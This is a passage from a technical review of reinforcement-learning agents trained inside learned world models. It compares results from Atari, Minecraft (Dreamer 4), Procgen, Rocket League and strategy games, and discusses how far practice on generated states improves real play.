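A more controlled experiment comes from Kim, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models*. Their method, ITC, tackles the duplicated or missing enemies that Simulus can generate because it draws each token independently. ITC keeps the network and its training as they are and changes only how the program picks the tokens of the next frame. Each position is filled either with a token copied from the previous frame or with a new one:

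score for copying = the probability the network gives that token at the new position − a cost for moving too far

score for a new token = the highest probability of any token at that position − a fixed penalty

The program looks for the combination with the highest total score, and it may copy each old token only once. Suppose the network gives the enemy a 50% chance of being in either of two squares. The program copies the old enemy into one of them and can fill the other with a nearby piece of background. If a new object appears and no nearby token matches it, the score for copying is close to 0, so the program generates a new token despite the penalty.

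On Atari 100k, ITC raised the interquartile mean from 0.99 for Simulus to 1.09. Both use the same network for the world model, so this is stronger evidence that more consistent generated states produce better players than the comparison between DIAMOND and IRIS. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because Kim and colleagues reported 0.99 for Simulus but Peng and colleagues got 0.91 when they reran it. That difference is almost as large as the improvement that either group reports.

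Scores on single games vary even more. Alonso and colleagues list Dreamer 3 at 9,234 points in Up N Down, while Peng and colleagues got 20,183 with another implementation of Dreamer 3. The ranking of the newest agents is therefore uncertain, but the progress since SimPLe is far too large to be noise.

| Agent | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Games at or above human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
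| SimPLe | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1 |
| IRIS | 1.05 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 10 |
| Dreamer 3 | 1.10 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 9 |
| DIAMOND | 1.46 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 11 |
| Simulus, rerun | 1.61 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 12 |
| EASimulus | 1.82 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 12 |

### Games the agents still play badly

EASimulus averages human level across the 26 games, but in eight of them it gets less than a quarter of the way from random play to the human score. This table includes five of those eight.

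| Game | Random | Human | EASimulus | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,406 | 0.03 |
| Alien | 228 | 7,128 | 740 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite | 65 | 4,335 | 580 | 0.12 |
| Hero | 1,027 | 30,826 | 7,273 | 0.21 |

Private Eye is a detective game with sparse rewards. With Dreamer 3's discount factor of 0.997, a reward 2,700 steps away (roughly three minutes of play) is discounted to about 0.0003 of its value, so even with a perfect world model, the agent would have little incentive to seek it. The agent must also find the reward at least once in its two hours of real play, or the world model has no example of it to learn from.

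Freeway has a similar problem in a milder form. The player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only when it reaches the other side. Random steps up and down almost never get it there, and the random player scores 0. Dreamer 3 also scored 0 in the comparison by Alonso and colleagues, while IRIS scored 31 and DIAMOND 33, both higher than the human score.

*Simple, Good, Fast* lowers the policy's sampling temperature to 0.01 specifically for Freeway. An agent whose policy only slightly favors "up" over "down" then presses "up" almost every time, so it gets across the road and discovers the reward. This works because Freeway rewards moving steadily in one direction, and it wouldn't help in a task that requires more varied actions.

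*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* points out that random play never reaches the later levels of Hero, Frostbite and Qbert, so a model trained on random play can't generate them. An agent that collects its own data can get further, but it has to reach each level first in the real game and then in the model. Suppose 200 of the 100,000 recorded steps show the second level. The model has very little data to learn that level from, and if rollouts start from random recorded states, only one in 500 will begin there. The agent will therefore practise the first level thousands of times before it gets any good at the second.

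Some games may be too complicated for a model to learn from two hours of play. The same paper trained transformers of increasing size on 100,000 steps from each game, and in six games the larger ones predicted unseen recordings worse, a sign that they were memorising. Agents trained in imagination are weak at three of those six games, Alien, Amidar and Ms. Pac-Man, but they play far better than the human at two others, Breakout and Gopher. Poor average predictions therefore can't fully explain the weak results. In Breakout, a model that predicts the ball and the paddle correctly can still train a good agent even if it makes many other mistakes.

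### Fixed recordings: planning and representation

The best-known result from fixed Atari recordings is MuZero Unplugged, which Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues presented in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021). From each recorded state, it searches through possible futures with its learned model to improve on its networks' initial move probabilities and value estimate. It then trains the networks to produce these improved answers directly. As the networks get better, searching again from the same states can improve the answers further.

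The agent never played the games during training, yet it achieved the best results at the time on the Atari part of RL Unplugged, a collection of recordings from the training of an older agent called DQN. It did so without any special penalty for going outside the recorded data.

MuZero Unplugged uses its predicted states for planning. The policy learns from them indirectly, because the search results are its training targets, but each target belongs to a situation that occurs in the recordings, not to a state reached by following the model for 15 steps. MuZero Unplugged also searches before each move when it plays the real game. Its success shows that a model learned from fixed recordings can support good play but, as with any planner, it doesn't show that a policy could have learned inside that model.

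JOWA, from *Scaling Offline Model-Based RL via Jointly-Optimized World-Action Model Pretraining* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), is a single agent that plays many games. One transformer learns both to predict the next frames and to estimate the value of each action. It learns these values from recorded steps. Predicting frames mainly shapes the *representation*, the internal description of the game that both tasks share, and keeps value learning stable in a large network. During play, JOWA also uses predicted states to plan a few steps ahead, which makes up for some of the errors in its value estimates.

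With 150 million parameters and 10% of the available recordings, JOWA reached 78.9% of human level on the games in its training data. Because the full set of recordings comes from long training runs, 10% of it is still many times more than the 100,000 steps per game that Atari 100k allows. JOWA's score is evidence that predicting states helps an agent learn what matters in a game, and that planning with predicted states is useful. It is not evidence for imagination training, because the policy never trains on rollouts.

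### Training only on generated Atari play

Few published experiments combine fixed Atari recordings with a policy trained on generated rollouts. One covers all 26 games, another covers five games with an unusual reward, and a third covers a modified version of a single game.

The experiment with all 26 games is in *Probing the Impact of Scale*. For each game, an expert agent trained with PPO in the real game, for up to about 100 million steps. It then recorded 100,000 steps of play, choosing a random action at step i with probability

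p = 1 − log₁₀(1 + i) / 5.

The dataset was meant to include both good play and mistakes, because a model trained only on perfect play fails as soon as the agent makes a mistake. The share of random actions falls to 40% after 1,000 steps, 20% after 10,000 and 0 at the end. Only about 9% of actions in the whole dataset are random, so it consists mostly of expert play.

A transformer learned to predict each game from recordings of it, and a new policy then trained entirely inside that model. The policy used the same learning algorithm, network and number of steps as the expert, with rollouts of 32 steps. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the expert, its median score in the real games was 0.77 and its mean was 0.75. It did better than the expert in Amidar, Gopher and Seaquest.

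This is the most direct and a fairly encouraging answer so far to whether a fixed set of Atari recordings can replace the game for training. A score of 1 here means the level of the PPO agent, which may itself be weak in a game like Seaquest, so the 0.77 isn't comparable with the human-normalized scores above. More importantly, the agent is compared with the expert and not with an agent trained by behavioural cloning on the same recordings. When nine out of ten recorded actions come from an expert, cloning might recover much of the expert's score too, so it is hard to say how much the generated states added.

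In four games, the paper compared policies trained in models of different sizes, with 16 runs each. A smaller transformer predicted unseen recordings better than a larger one in Amidar and Qbert, while the larger one did better in Demon Attack. In all three games, the policy trained in the more accurate model played significantly better. In Kung-Fu Master, two models of similar accuracy led to similar play. So although prediction error on held-out recordings is a poor guide in general, it can be a good one for choosing among models that differ only in size. A developer can measure this error without playing the game.

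Reward prediction was also a weak point. Across the 26 games, policies tended to do better where the separate reward predictor was more accurate, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.41. This fits the earlier point that errors in the predicted reward can matter more than errors in the generated image.

DeMoss, Duckworth and colleagues (2023), in *DITTO*, avoided predicted rewards altogether. Their agent practises in a Dreamer-style world model, but it earns its reward for staying close to an expert's recorded game. A rollout starts from one of the expert's states and runs for 15 steps. At each step, the program compares the agent's state in the model, a vector z, with the expert's state at the same moment, z′:

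reward = (z · z′) / max(‖z‖, ‖z′‖)²

The reward is 1 if the two vectors are identical, ½ if they point the same way but one is twice as long, and 0 if they are at right angles. Unlike an agent trained by plain behavior cloning, this agent makes mistakes in the model during training and learns to get back to where the expert would have been.

DeMoss and colleagues trained each world model on 1,000 recorded games and gave the agents between 4 and 1,000 expert games to imitate. In all five Atari games, DITTO reached or exceeded the expert's average score. It also did at least as well as two kinds of clone, one that learned from the screen and one that received the world model's own states. Because the second clone had the same inputs as DITTO, better inputs cannot explain any advantage DITTO had over it. The size of DITTO's advantage varied by game. In Ms. Pac-Man and Qbert, most methods matched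 the expert with only four expert games to learn from, which left little room for improvement.

DeMoss and colleagues also found that world models trained on a much weaker player's games worked about as well as those trained on the expert's. Only the quality of the games the agent imitated affected its final score. They suspect that both players had covered much the same parts of the game. If they are right, a developer could train the world model on plentiful mediocre recordings and give the agent a few good ones to imitate. But since the agent is rewarded for resembling the expert, the method isn't designed to find a better strategy than the expert's.

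The most recent of the three experiments uses ordinary game rewards and compares several world models under nearly the same conditions. In *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models*, Li, Park and colleagues (2026) modified Boxing so that half of the opponent's actions were replaced at random, and the models had no information about which ones. The recordings came from ten PPO agents at different stages of training, so they included both good and bad play. The policy was first trained to imitate the recorded play, then trained further on play generated by the world model, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitation policy. The table gives the average return in the real game over three training runs, and a negative number means the agent lost.

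| World model | Return in Boxing |
|---|---|
| NFWM | 77.4 ± 9.3 |
| Dreamer 3, limited to three frames of memory | 64.5 ± 6.3 |
| JEDI | 53.9 ± 6.4 |
| SMWM | 40.8 ± 38.3 |
| LeWM | −35.2 ± 24.0 |

Li and colleagues propose NFWM, whose encoder is exactly reversible and so keeps all the information in the screen. It predicts a probability distribution for the next state. JEDI, from *JEDI* (2026), is related to DIAMOND and applies diffusion to compressed states. The two models at the bottom, SMWM and LeWM, make a single prediction instead of sampling, which is a handicap against an opponent that moves at random. The policies trained in NFWM beat the clones they started from in all three runs. This is one of the few Atari results where imagination training on fixed recordings clearly improved on copying.

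The result also shows how much the choice of world model can matter. Every policy used the same recordings and had the clone penalty as a safeguard, yet returns ranged from −35 to 77. Some of that spread may come from the inputs, since each policy received its own model's features. Li and colleagues also measured how far generated states drifted from real ones as rollouts got longer. NFWM drifted little, while LeWM drifted more than SMWM and led to worse play. JEDI's states also kept drifting, but its policy kept its gains, so drift alone doesn't predict which model will produce a good player.

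With LeWM and SMWM, the policies improved at first, then lost much of that gain with further training. Li and colleagues saw this by testing the policies in the real game during training, which a developer with only the recordings couldn't do.

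## Evidence from Minecraft, Procgen and other games

Minecraft is a much harder test than any Atari game. The player explores an endless 3D landscape of blocks and makes tools from the materials in it. To get a diamond, the player has to cut wood, craft a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, craft a stone pickaxe to mine iron ore, smelt the ore in a furnace and craft an iron pickaxe. Experienced players take 20 minutes on average, or about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4, which appeared in September 2025, was the first agent to obtain diamonds after training only on recordings. It is also one of the few cases in which researchers measured how much practice on generated states helped.

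### Recordings and tasks

Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of play that contractors had recorded for VPT, an earlier Minecraft agent from OpenAI. This is more than a thousand times as much play as Atari 100k allows. The recordings contain the screen at 20 frames per second, every mouse and keyboard action, and events such as crafting an item.

Dreamer 4 uses the same discount factor as Dreamer 3, 0.997, which gives it an effective horizon of 333 steps, or just under 17 seconds of Minecraft. The reward for a diamond 24,000 steps away would be discounted to almost zero. Hafner and colleagues therefore defined 20 short tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a furnace, and rewarded the agent only for completing one. During the test, the agent works through a fixed list of 25 prompts that starts with ten logs and ends with diamonds.

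A clone that used Dreamer 4's world model and followed these prompts crafted an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of episodes, compared with 0.1% for a version without any task input. People worked out the intermediate goals that lead to the diamond, and Hafner and colleagues list discovering such goals automatically as future work.

### Three phases of training

In the first phase, Dreamer 4 learns to predict the game. One network compresses each frame, and a larger one, the dynamics model, predicts the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions. Together they have 2 billion parameters.

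The dynamics model generates frames by removing noise in steps, as flow models do. It needs only four passes through the network per frame because it is trained with *shortcut forcing*, which gives the network the step size as an extra input. The network learns the smallest steps from real frames, and learns each larger step by matching the combined result of two of its own steps half that size. For example, if one half-step would change a value by 2 and the next by 4, the network learns to change it by 6 in a single step.

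Hafner and colleagues measured the effect with the Fréchet Video Distance, where lower is better. An ordinary diffusion model with 64 passes per frame scored 306 but generated less than one frame per second. With four passes, it was 11 times as fast, but its score worsened to 875. Shortcut training lowered the score to 329 at the same speed. Training the network to predict clean frames, and measuring its error on those frames, then lowered it to 151. Hafner and colleagues suspect that the older target, the direction from noise to picture, leaves tiny errors that accumulate from frame to frame. Giving very noisy inputs less weight lowered the score further, to 102. With further changes to the network, the final model scored 57 and ran at 21 frames per second on one graphics processor, slightly faster than Minecraft.

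The second phase adds the policy and the reward model. The policy learns to predict the recorded actions, so it starts out imitating the recorded players, and the reward model learns to predict the recorded rewards. Both take the current task and the dynamics model's internal state as input, but the dynamics model doesn't receive the task. Recorded players who were mining iron usually had iron nearby, so a dynamics model that received the task might generate iron whenever the agent was supposed to find some.

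A similar problem affects the choice of recordings. In this phase, half of the clips are a random sample of all play, and the other half show the player completing one of the tasks. The policy learns only from the successful clips, since those are worth copying. The dynamics model learns only from the random sample, to avoid what Hafner and colleagues call optimistic generations.

Suppose digging into a cave wall exposes iron ore 2% of the time. In clips chosen because the player found iron, it happens every time, and in an equal mix of these and unselected clips, it happens 51% of the time. An agent trained in a dynamics model fitted to that mix would learn to dig into any wall it came across.

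In the third phase, imagination training, each rollout starts from a stretch of recorded play and continues with the policy's own actions. Dreamer 4 starts only one rollout from each stretch, whereas earlier Dreamer agents started many, so that training covers more situations. The critic learns from λ-returns, as in Dreamer 3. This phase updates only the policy and the critic.

The policy update ignores *how much* better or worse than expected a step turned out. Let D⁺ contain the generated steps whose return was at least as high as the critic's estimate, and D⁻ the steps whose return was lower. The loss is

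L = −½ · (average of ln π(a | s) over D⁺) + ½ · (average of ln π(a | s) over D⁻) + 0.3 · KL(π ‖ π_clone)

Minimising L makes the actions in D⁺ more likely and those in D⁻ less likely, whether a return beat the estimate by 0.01 or by 10. This weights tasks equally, even if their returns differ in size. It may also limit the damage from errors in the reward model, because an absurdly high return changes the policy no more than one slightly above the estimate. However, a false reward can still put all the steps that led to it into D⁺.

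The KL term penalises the policy for diverging from the clone. If the policy always takes the same action in some situation, the penalty is 0.3 × ln 2, or about 0.2, when the clone chose that action half the time, and about 2.1 when the clone chose it once in 1,000 times. The penalty is therefore fairly small when the agent becomes more consistent at something the players often did, and ten times as large when it adopts a trick they almost never used.

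### What practice in the model added

Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 episodes of the real game. Each episode lasted an hour and began with an empty inventory in a random world. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent obtained each item.

| Item | Clone trained from scratch | Gemma 3 clone | World-model clone | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden pickaxe | 86.5 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
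| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Iron ingot | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |

Dreamer 4 obtained every item up to the stone pickaxe in more than 90% of episodes. It crafted an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes and was the only agent to find diamonds, which it did in seven episodes (0.7%). The version of VPT that trained without playing the game never crafted even a wooden pickaxe, although it learned from 270,000 hours of web video.

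Hafner and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3, a Google model for images and text, to copy the contractors. It reached the iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the generated states, because the two agents also differ in their networks and pretraining.

The world-model clone is a much better control. It is Dreamer 4 after the second training phase, with the same network, recordings and inputs but no practice on generated states. Imagination training raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0%, far more than chance could explain with 1,000 episodes each. The agent with imagination training obtained diamonds in seven episodes and the clone in none. That difference is probably real, but the trained agent's true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.4%. The published figures also don't show how much results vary between training runs.

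Practice helped most in the later part of the task. The clone was already good at making wooden and stone pickaxes, and Dreamer 4 found iron ore only slightly more often. But the number of episodes with an iron ingot rose from 44% to 59% of the number with iron ore. Turning ore into an ingot requires building a furnace and moving the right items into it with the mouse.

Dreamer 4 was also faster. In successful episodes, it took an average of 9.9 minutes to get iron ore, compared with 14.3 for the clone, and 13.3 minutes to get an iron pickaxe, compared with 17.0. Training with discounted rewards discourages the detours that a clone copies from the contractors.

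Even so, more than half of Dreamer 4's advantage over an ordinary clone came before it trained on any generated frames. A clone trained from scratch made an iron pickaxe in 0.6% of episodes, and starting from the world model raised this to 16.9%. As with JOWA on Atari, learning to predict the game gave the agent a better internal representation of it. Some of this gain may have come from extra data, since the world model trained on all the recordings and the clone trained from scratch used only the successful clips.

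The only offline agents that Hafner and colleagues compared with Dreamer 4 were trained by behavioral cloning, and none used the recorded rewards. They left out an important comparison with an ordinary offline reinforcement-learning method trained on the world model's features, without any generated rollouts. If that method had made as many iron pickaxes as Dreamer 4, the result would have shown that the agent needed the rewards but not the generated states.

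The results don't show that recordings can replace playing the game. Dreamer 3 learned to find diamonds from 1,400 hours of its own play, without human recordings, though it could read its inventory directly and craft items with a single command. VPT also obtained diamonds, after 194,000 hours of reinforcement learning in the game.

### A person playing inside the model

Hafner and colleagues also had a person play inside the world model with a mouse and keyboard. For each of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, riding a boat or using a furnace, the player began from a given start frame. The player completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4's model and five in the large version of Oasis, the next best model. The player completed none in a smaller version of Oasis or in Lucid-v1, another Minecraft model.

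In Oasis, large structures appeared after the player had placed only a few blocks, which Hafner and colleagues call "autocompletion". This may come from the training recordings, where people who place a few blocks in a row usually go on to build something. An agent trained in such a model could learn that placing a few blocks is enough to produce a whole building.

But the player was trying to complete the tasks honestly, so the result of 14 out of 16 doesn't measure how easily an agent could exploit the model.

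The test also exposed two weaknesses. The model can use only the last 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds. That is at least six times as long as the memory of competing models, but too short to preserve a cave that the player left a minute ago. Items in the inventory are also sometimes unclear or change into something else. This is a serious fault because crafting in Minecraft requires specific items in exact amounts, such as three iron ingots for a pickaxe.

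Most gameplay videos don't include the player's actions, so Hafner and colleagues also tested how many of the recordings need them. They trained the model on all the video but supplied the actions for only 100 hours of it. On a scale where 0% is a model trained without actions and 100% is one trained with all of them, it scored 85% on PSNR and 100% on SSIM, two measures of how closely 16 generated frames match real ones. When they supplied actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape, the model still responded to actions fairly well in the game's two other worlds, scoring 76% on PSNR and 80% on SSIM. Whether an agent could learn as well in such a model is untested.

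### How a flawed model can still improve a policy

The policy improved even though the guarantees discussed earlier don't cover a model like this. The safe-horizon formula would allow only about one wrong step in 110,000, and a model that turns one inventory item into another surely makes mistakes much more often than that.

A likely reason is that Dreamer 4 began as a clone that could already do most of the tasks some of the time, so practice in the model mainly had to make it more reliable. Suppose smelting takes ten correct actions in a row. A clone that gets each action right 95% of the time succeeds in 60% of attempts. If practice raises that 95% to 98%, it succeeds in 82%.

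For the agent to learn this, the right click only has to lead to success more often than the wrong one in the model. Many of the model's faults don't affect that comparison. For example, if a cave changes shape behind the player, it does so after both good and bad clicks. Because each task is short, the agent can also practise much of what it needs within the model's 9.6 seconds of memory, but the model would be poorly suited to training an agent to find its way back to a distant cave.

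The penalty for diverging from the clone's behavior should also help, by keeping the agent near situations that the recordings cover. But the Dreamer 4 paper doesn't include an agent trained without this penalty, so its contribution is unknown. Hafner and colleagues report that the balance between the loss terms needed little adjustment. In Li, Krause and Hutter's experiments with a four-legged robot, by contrast, whether the robot walked at all depended on the weight of the uncertainty penalty.

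How much the agent exploited the model's errors is also unknown, because the paper doesn't compare the agent's returns in the model with its returns in the game. On the project page, Hafner and colleagues describe the reward model as accurate even in imagined scenes, but they give no error rate. The agent may have wasted part of its practice on successes that the reward model wrongly detected, and still improved.

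This explanation fits the results, since most of the gains were in reliability and speed at tasks the contractors had done many times. It also suggests that even if a model can make a decent clone more reliable, it may be useless for discovering a strategy that nobody recorded.

### Replications and successors

Several developers have rebuilt parts of Dreamer 4. The largest project is OpenDreamer, which a small team backed by the company Reactor released in July 2026. According to Noqta's *OpenDreamer* (2026), a software company's blog post, the project reproduces the Minecraft world model with 1.6 billion parameters and includes the full code for training that model. The initial release lacked the code for imitating the players and for imagination training.

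Two smaller projects use simpler tasks. *Dreamer 4 in PyTorch* applies the design to simulated control problems, and its developers say it is not a complete reproduction. *Dreamer V4 (from-scratch)* does include imagination training, but its first published agent learned only to catch a ball in a cup. None of the three tests the most important result here, the increase from 16.9% to 29.0% for the iron pickaxe.

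*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, describes later attempts to fix weaknesses of the general approach. Horizon Imagination removes noise from several future frames in parallel to reduce the compute needed for long rollouts. World-VLA-Loop trains robot policies in a video model, then uses the improved policy's rollouts to update the model. Hafner and colleagues suggest adding small amounts of corrective play to Dreamer 4. Adding new rollouts or corrective play would probably help, but the agent would no longer be learning from a fixed dataset.

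### Procgen levels the agent has never seen

Dreamer 4 was tested in new Minecraft worlds, but its training recordings also came from many different worlds. *Imagined Autocurricula* tests generalisation from much less variety, using seven of Procgen's two-dimensional games. For each game, the recordings contain a million steps from 200 levels, mixing expert, mediocre and random play. The final test uses levels outside those 200.

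The world model is a diffusion model like DIAMOND's, with five denoising steps and a memory of four frames. The agent, IMAC, trains entirely inside it, on rollouts of 5 to 22 steps. What is new is how it chooses where to practise. Half of the time, a rollout starts from a random recorded state. Otherwise, it usually starts from a state that earned a high score in an earlier rollout:

score = (1/T) · Σₜ Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ · max(0, δₖ)

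Here T is the length of the rollout, and δ is the same error as in Sutton's maze, positive when a step turned out better than the critic predicted. The score is high for states where the agent has just done better than predicted, which suggests it still has something to learn there. Once the critic predicts the good result, the score falls and the agent moves on to other states. The program also gives some priority to states it hasn't used for a long time, because their scores may be out of date.

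The table gives the average return on unseen levels over three training runs. Its second column shows the best of six offline methods that don't use a world model.

| Game | Best method without a world model | World model, random start states | IMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| Ninja | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
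| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

IMAC did best in all seven games, with returns 17% to 47% higher than those of the best method without a world model. (The paper's text gives this gain as 35% in Maze, but its figures give 25%.) IMAC was compared with offline reinforcement-learning methods as well as behavioural cloning, a comparison that is missing for Dreamer 4. The reinforcement-learning methods were fairly easy to beat here. Three of them did worse than behavioural cloning in every game, and the Decision Transformer beat cloning only in Maze. In Jumper, for example, conservative Q-learning scored 2.24 and cloning scored 3.92.

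Ordinary imagination training, which uses random start states, was barely better than the best method without a world model, scoring slightly higher in four games, the same in one and slightly lower in two. The generated states clearly helped only when the agent also chose its start states. Testing only the ordinary version could therefore lead a developer to blame the world model's inaccuracy when much of the problem was how the agent used the model.

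Choosing start states this way has a risk that the paper doesn't examine. If the world model wrongly makes a coin appear, the agent does surprisingly well, and the scoring method then selects the same state for more practice. The results on real levels suggest that this didn't happen often enough to spoil the training. The problem could matter more in a game where the model makes many errors in the agent's favour.

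Only the agent has to deal with the test levels, because the world model's rollouts start from recorded states in the 200 training levels. The comparison also doesn't include an agent trained in the games themselves, so it doesn't show how much of the possible return IMAC achieved.

### Genie 3, SIMA 2 and MIRA

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 creates 3D worlds that a user can explore in real time from a text description, but these worlds provide little evidence about training. DeepMind has reported that its agent SIMA 2, which follows instructions in 3D games, can improve by practising in them. However, there seems to be no published experiment in which SIMA 2 trained only in Genie 3's worlds and then played better in an ordinary game.

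Such an experiment would also be hard to interpret. A world invented from a description doesn't copy an existing game, so researchers can't check whether the same actions have the same results in both. They could only test whether the agent's skills carry over to a different game. Genie 3's controls also limit which skills an agent could learn. Hafner and colleagues couldn't include it in their Minecraft comparison because it supported only camera movements and one general "interact" button.

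*Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* presents MIRA, a July 2026 model of the car-football game Rocket League. Its training data was 10,000 hours of two-against-two matches in which copies of a single bot, Nexto, drove all the cars. The model takes the key presses of all four players and generates each player's view at 20 frames per second. It can also drive any car that has no player, which would give a learning agent opponents to practise against. Researchers could train an agent in MIRA and test it in the real Rocket League, but the paper doesn't report doing this.

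They did measure how well the model follows the controls. They trained a separate network to recognise from video which of nine keys a player is pressing, then compared its accuracy on generated clips with its accuracy on real clips that had only been compressed and decoded. The ratio of the two is 1 if key presses are equally recognisable in both. Across different models, this ratio had a correlation of 0.84 with people's judgement of how well each model followed the controls.

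This ratio kept rising with more recordings after the image scores had stopped improving, and it kept rising later in training, when the pictures were already about as good as they would get. A developer who judged the model by its pictures would therefore stop collecting data too early. The model also responded less well to rarely used keys than to common ones, so an agent would learn least about the actions that the recorded players seldom took.

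MIRA's generated matches can run for hours without the picture breaking down, but some of its errors would matter a great deal to an agent:

- A ball that nobody touches tends to start rolling towards a goal, because the ball is almost never still in the recordings. An agent might learn to wait for it.
- The car sometimes acts on its own, with about 80 boosts and 30 jumps in 40 minutes of human play. This is most obvious at kickoff, where the bots nearly always boost. An agent could learn that it needn't press the key, and then be slow to the ball in the real game.
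- The score sometimes goes wrong just after a goal, which is when an agent rewarded for goals would most need it to be right.

Researchers don't yet know whether these errors would ruin an agent or only slow it down. They could find out fairly easily because they already have a strong opponent in Nexto, which learned by playing the real Rocket League.

### Language agents in simulated software

Outside games, the Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports a similar experiment that did include the final test. A language model learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions to simulate software such as command lines and search engines, and other language models then trained as agents inside the simulation. One agent practised only on searches of invented worlds, and its score on a test of real web research rose from 34.0 to 50.3. An agent trained with a live search engine for the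 same 60 steps reached 45.6. Training in the plain simulation slightly lowered another agent's score on a test of using software tools, from 32.4 to 31.5. The score rose to 36.1 only when the simulator received detailed instructions on how to respond and which errors to introduce.

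## Evidence from StarCraft and other strategy games

In a strategy game such as StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and train armies to destroy each other's bases. These games are hard to model for several reasons. Fog of war hides most of what the opponent is doing. A player may command dozens of units at once, and an attack's success depends on what all of them do together. The rules are exact, so small errors in modeling a player's resources can matter. The benefit of a decision made in the first minute may not appear until the game ends.

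A model that receives only the agent's own actions treats the opponent's choices as part of the game's rules.

### Opponents as part of the dynamics

Suppose a player has to choose early between expanding the economy and building defences. The player can't see whether the opponent is building up slowly or rushing, which means attacking early. The table gives the player's chance of winning.

| | Opponent builds up | Opponent rushes |
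|---|---|---|
| Player expands | 80% | 10% |
| Player defends | 50% | 90% |

In the recordings, opponents rush in 10% of games. A model that perfectly fits these recordings predicts a win rate of 73% for expanding and 54% for defending, so an agent trained in it learns to expand every time. If the agent then plays an opponent who rushes in 70% of games, expanding wins 31% of the time, while defending would have won 78%. The agent learned the wrong choice for this opponent even though the model accurately represented the rules and the recorded opponents.

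Writing b for the opponent's action shows where the problem comes from:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_opponent(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

The first factor on the right describes the opponent's habits, and the second describes the rules, which are the same for every opponent. A model that receives only the agent's action a learns a blend of the two. If it also receives b, it can learn the rules separately, and a developer can later combine them with a different opponent. The recordings must still include some rushes, or the model cannot learn what a rush does to an undefended base.

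In *Co-Learning Empirical Games & World Models*, Smith and Wellman (2024) measured how much the variety of recorded players affects world models. They used Harvest, a game in which two players pick apples in an orchard and can briefly remove each other from play. They recorded one random policy and two that had learned to play strategically, then trained world models on different combinations of these recordings, each totaling a million steps. Each model received both players' actions. They tested the models on every pairing of these three policies and a fourth that no model had seen.

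| Policies in the training data | Prediction loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| First strategic policy | 5.33 |
| Second strategic policy | 4.25 |
| Both strategic policies | 3.76 |
| Random policy | 3.63 |
| All three | 1.45 |

Training on random play alone gave a lower loss than training on either strategic policy alone. This resembles the Othello result, in which a model trained on random games learned the rules better than one trained on championship games. However, the model trained on both strategic policies predicted the most observations correctly, 83%, compared with 68% for the model trained on all three policies. Since the loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes, the likely explanation is that the more varied data made the model less confident when it was wrong.

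Smith and Wellman then trained a new policy against the fourth player, first on generated play and later in the real game. It reached a return of 31.2, compared with 23.0 for a policy that had the same amount of real play but no practice in the model. With a poor world model, the return was 26.1, and the difference from 23.0 was within the noise. During practice, the policy's returns in the model differed greatly from its returns in the real game. The training program could also query the fourth player's policy for its action in any generated situation. A developer with only recordings would have to train a clone of the opponent, which would have its own errors.

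Knowing one opponent well isn't enough if opponents can adapt. In the example above, an opponent who notices that the agent always expands will start rushing. The agent can avoid being exploited by expanding at random with probability 4/11, which wins about 61% of the time whatever the opponent does.

PSRO searches for such mixtures in games too large for a table. It keeps a set of policies, plays them against each other to estimate the payoffs, and computes a mixture that no player could improve on by switching to another policy in the set. It then trains a new policy to do as well as possible against that mixture, adds it to the set and repeats the process. Smith and Wellman added a world model that learns from all these games and helps to train each new policy. After 3.2 million 20-step stretches of real play in Harvest, their version found a mixture that no policy from either method could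 improve on. After 20 million stretches, players using ordinary PSRO's best mixture could still gain 5.5 points in total by switching policies.

Smith and Wellman also tried to play fewer real games by estimating the payoffs inside the world model, but the estimates were too inaccurate to use. A mixture of policies depends on the size of each payoff, so ranking the policies correctly isn't enough.

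MuZero avoids the opponent problem in chess, shogi and Go because its model treats both players' moves as actions. The dynamics therefore don't depend on the opponent's habits, and the search looks for good moves for each side. MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that had the rules built in. But these games have no hidden information or chance events. MuZero also searched before every move and learned from new games it continually played against itself, rather than from fixed recordings.

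### Small battles with many units

Most StarCraft experiments with world models use the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles with no economy. A separate agent controls each unit and sees only what is nearby. Battles are named after their units, with m for Marines, s for Stalkers, z for Zealots, c for Colossi, h for Hydralisks and zg for Zerglings. In "3s vs 5z", three Stalkers fight five Zealots, and in "8m" each side has eight Marines.

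In SMAC, the game's built-in AI controls the enemy and doesn't adapt. Agents face the same opponent in training and testing, so SMAC doesn't measure how well they handle unfamiliar opponents.

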